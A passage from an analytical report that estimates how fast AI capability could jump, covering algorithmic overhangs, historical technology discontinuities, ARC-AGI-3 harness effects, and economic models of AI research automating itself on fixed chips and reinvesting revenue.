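| Chips 1.49-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold | 20 times | 20 points | 17 months |
| Chips 1.49-fold a year, algorithms 1.5-fold | 5 times | 10 points | 9 months |
| Chips 1.49-fold a year only | 2.2 times | 5 points | 4 months |

The middle row uses the rate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues give for small training runs, which might continue during a ban on large ones. The top row better fits a halt by one developer, because its rivals would keep finding and publishing better methods.

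Laboratories paused some of their training in August and September 2026, but a pause of a few weeks is too short to test these estimates. At 4.5-fold growth a year, waiting two weeks adds about 6 per cent to the effective compute of the next run, worth 0.4 ECI points, and waiting two months adds less than two points. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to earlier releases, gives a 90 per cent confidence range of 162 to 171 points for a frontier model in early September 2026, so catch-up after such a short pause would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models.

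### A cheap insight on existing hardware

The oldest of these arguments concerns a missing idea. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular forecast that cheap hardware as powerful as the human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. The forecast's weak step was the assumption that the software would soon follow the hardware. Sandberg pointed out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without machine intelligence improving as radically.

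Shulman and Sandberg reasoned that if hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will need about as much computing as its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. Further progress will then have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing idea, so when they find it they will immediately be able to run many copies, or much faster ones. Human-level AI should therefore bring gradual gains if it arrives early and sudden gains if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that it would arrive late and still bring gradual gains.

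Shulman and Sandberg expected a developer at the limit of its hardware to have little room for copies, but modern training weakens this part of their argument. The worked example above gives such a developer between 4 million and 35 million worker-years. Training takes so much more compute than running a single copy that even an AI developed early could provide a large workforce. The developer would still lack the hardware for a much larger training run.

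A new training method can get around that limit because it raises effective compute without new chips. A hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would add 30 ECI points, as much as a hundredfold increase in budget. The developer also would not need a run of the usual length. If its runs normally take eight months, a one-month run with the new method would still have 12.5 times the effective compute of the last model, which would add about 16 points, or 14 months of progress.

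A late discovery could also be worth more than an early one. Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs, as Transformers did compared with LSTMs. With the same made-up scaling exponents as before, 0.06 for the old method and 0.09 for the new, a method that halves the compute needed to match a run of $10^{17}$ FLOP would cut it about 3,400-fold for a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If researchers had found the method when $10^{17}$ FLOP was the most they could afford, its advantage would have grown over years of scaling up, but researchers who found it now could get the whole gain in their next model.

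There is reason to doubt that developers will find such a method, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes made to Transformers since 2017 have not had this growing advantage. Even if they did find one, a small test would not reveal its full value, so they would have to try it at larger and larger sizes. That would take experimental compute, and the gains would appear in stages, though well-funded researchers might get through those stages in weeks.

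### Jumps in older technologies

The history of technology gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends, in areas ranging from ship size to superconductors. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

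*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Twelve of the 38 trends contained such a jump, and on average these jumps made up 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the rate 8 per cent.

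Some of the cases resemble ways AI could make a sudden jump. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of the trend, or only 11 to 13 years ahead if the trend is taken to be the accelerating growth of warships. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, showed that a builder can create a jump by spending enough, but the ship's owners never filled its cargo holds, and it ran at a loss for years.

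The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, looks more like an overhang. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians.

Nuclear weapons came from a new scientific idea and a project that cost about 23 billion dollars at 2018 prices. Over about a thousand years before them, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from about half that of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so an expensive breakthrough can produce a sudden gain in capability without a sudden gain in capability per dollar.

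Printing is the nearest parallel to expensive training followed by cheap copies. After its invention, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. The researchers saw this as a faster trend, with no jump that stood out from those in nearby centuries. But their data points were 50 or 100 years apart, so they could easily have missed a decade-long surge.

The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no discontinuity of more than ten years. That threshold is too high to rule out sudden gains here, because several years of progress in one release would count as sudden under the definition used for frontier models. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and one chess program was four years ahead in 2008.

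Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress. After that, the record rose 5.7 degrees a year, up from about 0.4. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

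### The jump that came with reasoning models

The ECI may show the same combination of a jump and a faster trend. Epoch AI fits one line to record-setting reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, and another to record-setting models of older kinds, which rises 6. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the older line at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate.

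Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of capability. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best choice was two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and the second line two to three times as steep as the first. So the frontier's acceleration may have included a modest jump, which comparing yearly rates alone would miss.

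The evidence for the jump is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. In September 2024, the 90 per cent ranges around the two lines overlap, and several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data almost as well. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the pace changed in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If progress had already sped up by then, some of the apparent jump is part of the faster trend.

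The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on. There was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

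Reasoning models are the best recent example of a new method that got more out of existing hardware. The possible initial jump was less than 5 points, while the line for reasoning models rose about 25 points over the next 21 months. Most of the gain came while developers were scaling up the approach, which took more compute for both training and inference. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater inference compute, because all three increased within a few months.

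### A steady index and an abrupt benchmark

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been much more abrupt. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change". All three scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software through which a model plays the games.

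The ECI frontier, meanwhile, rose only about four points between early March and June, from 158.6 to 162.5, roughly in line with its trend. Much of the contrast comes from how the two scales work. In the kind of statistical model that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, a system of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger systems. The table follows an imaginary model whose ability rises by one point every month, on two tests of the same difficulty.

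| Month | Score on a test with $a = 0.1$ | Score on a test with $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 43% | 5% |
| 5 | 48% | 27% |
| 7 | 52% | 73% |

The same steady improvement looks slow on the first test and sudden on the second. A very low score on a steep test is also a poor guide to how far off success is. Someone who saw only the 0.7 per cent score in month 1 could not have known that the model would score 73 per cent six months later.

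Scores on games whose rules a player has to discover probably rise steeply with ability. ARC Prize found a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. In the most favourable conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. A small improvement in working out the rules could therefore turn a failed game into an efficient win.

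Steepness cannot explain every large gap in scores, though. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were only half a point apart on the ECI, at 161.1 and 161.6. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the standard version of that test, about a quarter of Opus 5's score. Even on the steep test in the table, an extra half point on the ECI would raise a score of 7.8 per cent only to about 12 per cent. Either the ARC-AGI-3 games depend on skills that the ECI barely captures, or the test conditions suited one model better than the other.

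OpenAI blamed the standard harness, which discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to rely on the notes it had kept. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for Sol when it kept its reasoning and summarised old material as a game went on. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

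Astra gained even more from similar settings, which raised its best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. With them, it reached 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none. On games that it solved both with and without the settings, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised news reports, including its own, for setting Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8, since the two models had played under different conditions.

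These settings needed no new training run and made the test cheaper. Scores jumped largely because the test now captured more of an ability the models already had, using features OpenAI already offered to customers. Anyone who had followed only the standard scores could have mistaken this for an inexpensive discovery that suddenly let existing hardware do more. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness is better evidence of a sudden gain in ability, though only in games with fixed rules and clear goals.

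Broad measures also tend to be smoother because they average many things. A jump in one benchmark score raises the ECI only a little unless other scores rise too. Grace found a similar difference among older technologies. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends.

Sometimes the narrow measure matters most. Aeroplanes' speed and range improved gradually, but they couldn't make transatlantic travel faster until one could cross the ocean without stopping. In 1919 two British airmen did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, a speed that would have taken centuries to reach on the previous trend. Anyone who had tracked the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted this. An employer who needs an AI to finish a whole job unaided may see a similar jump,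 even while the ECI rises by little more than a point a month.

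## When AI research can accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips

AI research is one of the jobs that an AI might learn to do unaided. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1 per cent. That saving is small by itself. But if better models find larger savings, and those savings make still better models possible, a developer could keep accelerating its research without buying more chips, and the cost of hardware would no longer limit the pace.

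### The loop and its three terms

Cunningham and colleagues build on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, researchers add to a stock of technology, and the size of the stock affects how hard it is to add more. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find as the stock has grown, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

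AI adds a second effect. Better algorithms raise the capability of the models that a developer can train with the same compute. More capable models do more of the research, and the extra research effort produces better algorithms. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers running on inference compute, and experimental compute. With $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $R$ for research effort and $C$ for capability, progress accelerates by itself if

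$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The return to research, $r$, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort responds to capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capability responds to efficiency.

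The product works like Yudkowsky's $k$. If it is 0.5, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on until the gains die out.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, $r$ equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes $r$ equal to 1. For the response of capability to efficiency, they use the slope of 6.5 ECI points per e-fold of compute, on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute. They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they solve for the value that would be high enough:

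$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15.$$

Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over those 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56.

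Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures people's productivity at their own tasks, and labour is only one input to research. But 9 per cent is an average, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The comparison also mixes two models, since the survey comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points from Opus 4.8.

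The result is sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold estimate, but Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, $r$ rises to $\ln(10)/\ln(3)$, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. A gain of 9 per cent a point would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The table shows this calculation, which is not in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, next to theirs.

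| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | Return to research, $r$ | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | 5.6-fold |

The conclusion reverses again in the last row, which may be closer to present conditions. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is growing faster than it used to.

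The tenfold estimate also fits badly with the slope. At 6.5 points per e-fold, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would add 15 ECI points a year, but the frontier has been gaining only 14, and growth in training compute must account for some of those. A more consistent calculation starts from how many points better algorithms add each year. If research effort triples every year, a gain of 9 per cent a point is enough only if algorithms supply almost 13 of the 14 points. The halved slope implies that they supply 9, which puts the threshold at about 12 per cent. The original slope implies that they supply 3.5, which puts it at about 31 per cent.

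On these figures, AI research was probably not accelerating by itself in mid-2026. It could have been close to doing so, though, if Ho is right that training compute has grown little recently, because most of the gain would then have come from algorithms.

### What developers report about their own research

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Like the productivity surveys, this figure probably overstates the gain in research.

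Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to measuring the judgement that research needs, but an advantage in individual decisions doesn't show how much faster a whole project would go.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding is hard to interpret without the starting level. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. It could now be a tenth of research compute or nearly all of it.

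On the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Evidence from outside the companies is weaker still. A METR study of experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 found that AI made them less productive. Even the twofold gain at the top of the range in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers works out to only about 4 per cent a point over 16 points, which is below every threshold in the table.

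A second way to estimate the response uses spending. If developers divide their research budgets efficiently, then

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma \times S_K,$$

where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and $\gamma$ is the value of a more capable model compared with more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues take $\gamma$ to be between 0.15 and 0.3, from estimates made in 2023. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a developer would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and at the lower value of $\gamma$ even the whole budget would fall slightly short. At the 7 per cent threshold, it would need to spend between a quarter and a half. No developer publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

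Spending more on AI agents that do research may also bring quickly diminishing returns. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, on a model whose training people had already worked hard to speed up. A more capable agent might not stop at the same point.

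### If AI does all of the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen once AI could do every part of AI research. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress that accelerates through better software, without more hardware.

Full automation makes the condition much easier to meet. If developers double the efficiency with which models run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1 per cent. Today the same gain raises research effort by only about 0.56 per cent, based on the fourfold survey figure. With full automation, progress accelerates as long as $r$ is greater than one.

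Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. When efficiency triples every year, a doubling takes nearly eight months. If researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work, each later doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the previous one.

| Return to research, $r$ | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 25 months |
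| 1.0 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold, which corresponds to 45 ECI points at the usual slope, or a little over three years of recent progress. Even with $r$ at 0.8, a fully automated developer would achieve this gain in about two years, although its progress would be slowing. The initial speed-up can therefore matter as much as whether $r$ is above or below one.

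To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compared progress in software with growth in the number of researchers. They estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, halfway between an eight-month estimate for pretraining and a four-month estimate for running models, which includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, so $r$ was probably above one.

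They also looked at algorithms outside AI, in case a future AI system uses very different methods. In a study of many kinds of algorithm working on large data sets, close to half had hardly improved in several decades, while about a quarter had taken less than a year, on average, to double in efficiency. A high return for today's language models may therefore not carry over to whatever replaces them.

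Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates depend on the initial speed-up, on $r$, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

Full automation may be some way off, and forecasters disagree about its effects. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR survey from August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. These forecasts are compatible because AI could build its successor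 without tripling the pace of progress.

### Efficiency and capability must both improve

Most models of this loop measure research effort in a single unit, so in these models, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

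Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability, in his model, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI gets from each unit of inference compute on those tasks, so it includes doing a task better as well as more cheaply. As in Davidson's framework, the tasks that only people can do limit the total. With $L$ human researchers, a share $\alpha$ of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

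$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. At his value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase in research, and automating 90 per cent allows an increase of more than 360-fold.

An explosion requires the returns to efficiency and capability to both be above one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold research back. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no additional automated researchers.

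The efficiency return is Eth and Davidson's $r$, applied to running models instead of training them. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. His efficiency figure is a weighted average of four studies, with half the weight on the fall in inference prices.

He measures capability with METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. He calculates a capability return of 3.45.

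Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in the 49 per cent of simulations where both returns were above one. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of simulations in the fastest fifth that produced one.

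The capability return depends on how much of the research work consists of very long tasks, and there is little data on those. Only 15 of the METR tasks he used took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. When he included tasks longer than an hour in the estimate, each doubling of the horizon automated only about 30 per cent of the remaining work. With the other inputs unchanged, that would cut the capability return to about 1.4.

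Tadepalli's model includes only the compute needed to run AI researchers. He leaves out the chips they would need for experiments and for training the next model, and says a shortage of either could prevent an explosion. Treating experimental compute as a research input would raise the estimated past growth of research effort to about 3.2-fold a year and lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8. He also leaves out factors that could make an explosion more likely. For example, if an AI chose research directions better than any person, he would treat that only as an efficiency gain on that task.

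### Whether experiments need more chips

Automated researchers usually have to test promising ideas, and testing takes compute. If every idea needs a large experiment, adding researchers on a fixed stock of chips just makes the wait for chips longer. But if researchers can design better experiments or learn enough from small ones, their extra thinking can replace some of the compute.

Whitfill and Wu show how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace research compute. They write it as $\sigma$, the same letter that Tadepalli uses for tasks. Their conditions for an explosion under full automation are, in terms of $r$:

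| Labour and research compute | Condition on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Substitutes ($\sigma$ above 1) | $r$ is above 1 |
| Borderline case ($\sigma$ equal to 1) | $r$ times labour's share of research inputs is above 1 |
| Complements ($\sigma$ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

Whitfill and Wu find the condition for complements fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI. An explosion is also hard to reach in the borderline case. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share of research inputs at about two-thirds. That leaves a third for labour and cuts the effective return about threefold, to below one. An explosion would then need $r$ to be above three, near the top of the 1 to 4 range that Tadepalli gives for Eth and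 Davidson's estimates.

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured research compute in ordinary units, their estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes.

They then measured research compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support. If a company's research compute and the size of a frontier training run both grow tenfold, the company can run only as many of these experiments as before. On this measure $\sigma$ was -0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two results differ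 because compute became much cheaper while the price of frontier-sized experiments rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same training-compute data on both sides of their frontier-experiment equation, so the very close fit is not much reassurance. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes.

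Davidson had already answered an earlier version of the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American manufacturing, which put $\sigma$ for labour and capital at about 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, even unlimited AI labour could speed it up only so far. With equal weight on labour and compute, the limit is

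$$\text{maximum speed-up} = 2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

| $\sigma$ | Maximum speed-up with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,000-fold |

Davidson doubted that a limit of sixfold could be right, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process, most of which has no close parallel in a factory. He also noted that in such studies the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas full automation would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. When eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if everyone in their field were as good as the best, their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

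Better algorithms also let experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This might not ease the bottleneck if only experiments near the size of a frontier training run matter, because developers keep making those runs larger. Davidson answered that training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

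This is a good argument against a $\sigma$ of zero, which would make frontier experiments indispensable. It is a weaker argument against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and could have made up for the missing experiments.

Davidson thought $\sigma$ was most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. He put the probability of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, and called the numbers very tentative. He defined an explosion as software alone raising effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. At the usual slope, that is about 75 ECI points, or more than five years of recent progress.

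### When better algorithms need larger training runs

A shortage of training compute could also stop the loop. Some methods pay off mainly in large runs, and Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme version of this to show what could go wrong. With $T$ for training compute, they suppose that

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that $T$ is 100 and $A$ is 50, so capability is 5,000. If researchers double $A$ to 100, capability doubles to 10,000. But if automated researchers then raise $A$ to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 and the loop stalls, because the training run is too small to use the better algorithms.

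If the developer later doubles its training compute to 200, capability rises fourfold, to 40,000, because the new chips let it immediately use part of the overhang of unused algorithms. Capability could therefore rise little during a period of automated research on fixed hardware, then jump when the next data centre opens.

It is unclear how closely real AI development resembles this case. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because their companies kept increasing the size of their runs. If companies stopped getting new chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

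Training also takes time. Eth and Davidson note that each new generation of AI could take months to train, however quickly automated researchers come up with ideas. Developers can use better algorithms to shorten the runs, but they can't use the same efficiency gain to make the model more capable. If a method doubles efficiency, a developer can match its last model in half the time, or train for just as long with twice the effective compute.

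### Growth spurts

The elasticities in the loop can change as AI improves, so acceleration can start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think spurts are likely because AI will speed up some parts of model development much more than others.

For example, suppose training involves two processes that both use compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If the efficiencies of the processes are $A_1$ and $A_2$, overall efficiency is

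$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Let both start at 2, which makes $A$ equal to 1. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, $A$ rises to 1.8. If AI makes it a thousand times as efficient, $A$ is still just under 2, because the first process now uses nearly all of the compute. Progress can resume only if AI learns to improve the first process too.

A spurt can also end because a method is already close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips achieves half the performance the hardware allows, better code can at most double that performance. Doubling overall efficiency is worth about 4.5 ECI points, or four months of recent progress. A gain of that size within weeks would be sudden, but it would not be the start of an explosion.

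Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where a computer can check the result with little compute, as when an agent makes a model run faster. Checking whether a new model design will work at scale takes much more. AI capabilities could likewise advance unevenly, accelerating in programming, mathematics and optimisation but improving slowly at work that needs scarce data or is hard to judge. Those faster gains would be enough for AI to keep speeding up AI research. The developer's own research would accelerate dramatically, but most of its customers would notice much less improvement. This gap might not last, because an AI that is good only at optimisation might still discover a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

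## When revenue pays for the next round of compute

Customers affect the pace of AI research because they pay for chips. If a more capable model earns more, or leads investors to expect that its successor will, the developer can buy more compute, train a better model and earn more again. The extra chips can also relieve shortages that might stall automated research if the number of chips stayed fixed.

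### How two weak loops can combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Real growth would hit limits that the model leaves out, but the simulation suggests that a little automation in other sectors can add a lot to the effect of automating AI research.

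Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition for AI development. A gain in capability can lead to further gains in three ways. More capable AI improves algorithms directly. It also brings in money for training compute and data, and money for the compute that research uses. Progress accelerates if the further gains add up to more than the original one. In the notation of the research-only condition, this is

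$$r\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) \;+\; r\,s\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C} \;>\; 1.$$

Here $Y$ is the money available, $T$ is training compute, $D$ is data, and $s$ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to research compute. $Y$ can stand for the whole economy's output or one developer's revenue. The formula assumes that doubling $Y$ doubles the rate at which developers add compute and data.

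Suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large through research, and another 0.6 times as large through purchases of compute. With only one of these loops, the gains would shrink each round and add up to 2.5 times the original. With both, each round's gain is 1.2 times the previous one, so the gains keep growing.

The two loops can run at different speeds. If research responds within months but chips take two years to arrive, research multiplies each gain from new chips by 2.5 before the next chips come. Chip purchases then return 0.6 times that larger gain, so each new round of chips brings 1.5 times the gain of the last, though the developer still has to wait two years for it.

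Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the economic terms, but the figures they collected allow a rough calculation. In those figures, AI companies' revenue typically grows about threefold a year. The frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, so if better models cause all the revenue growth, each point raises revenue by about 8 per cent. The table uses a slope of 6.5, sets $r$ to 1 and $s$ to two-thirds, and leaves out data. Its lower rows use a twofold gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points instead of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

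| Gain in research productivity | Share of revenue growth due to better models | Research loop | Training compute | Research compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| 4-fold | Half | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 2-fold | All | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| 2-fold | Half | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

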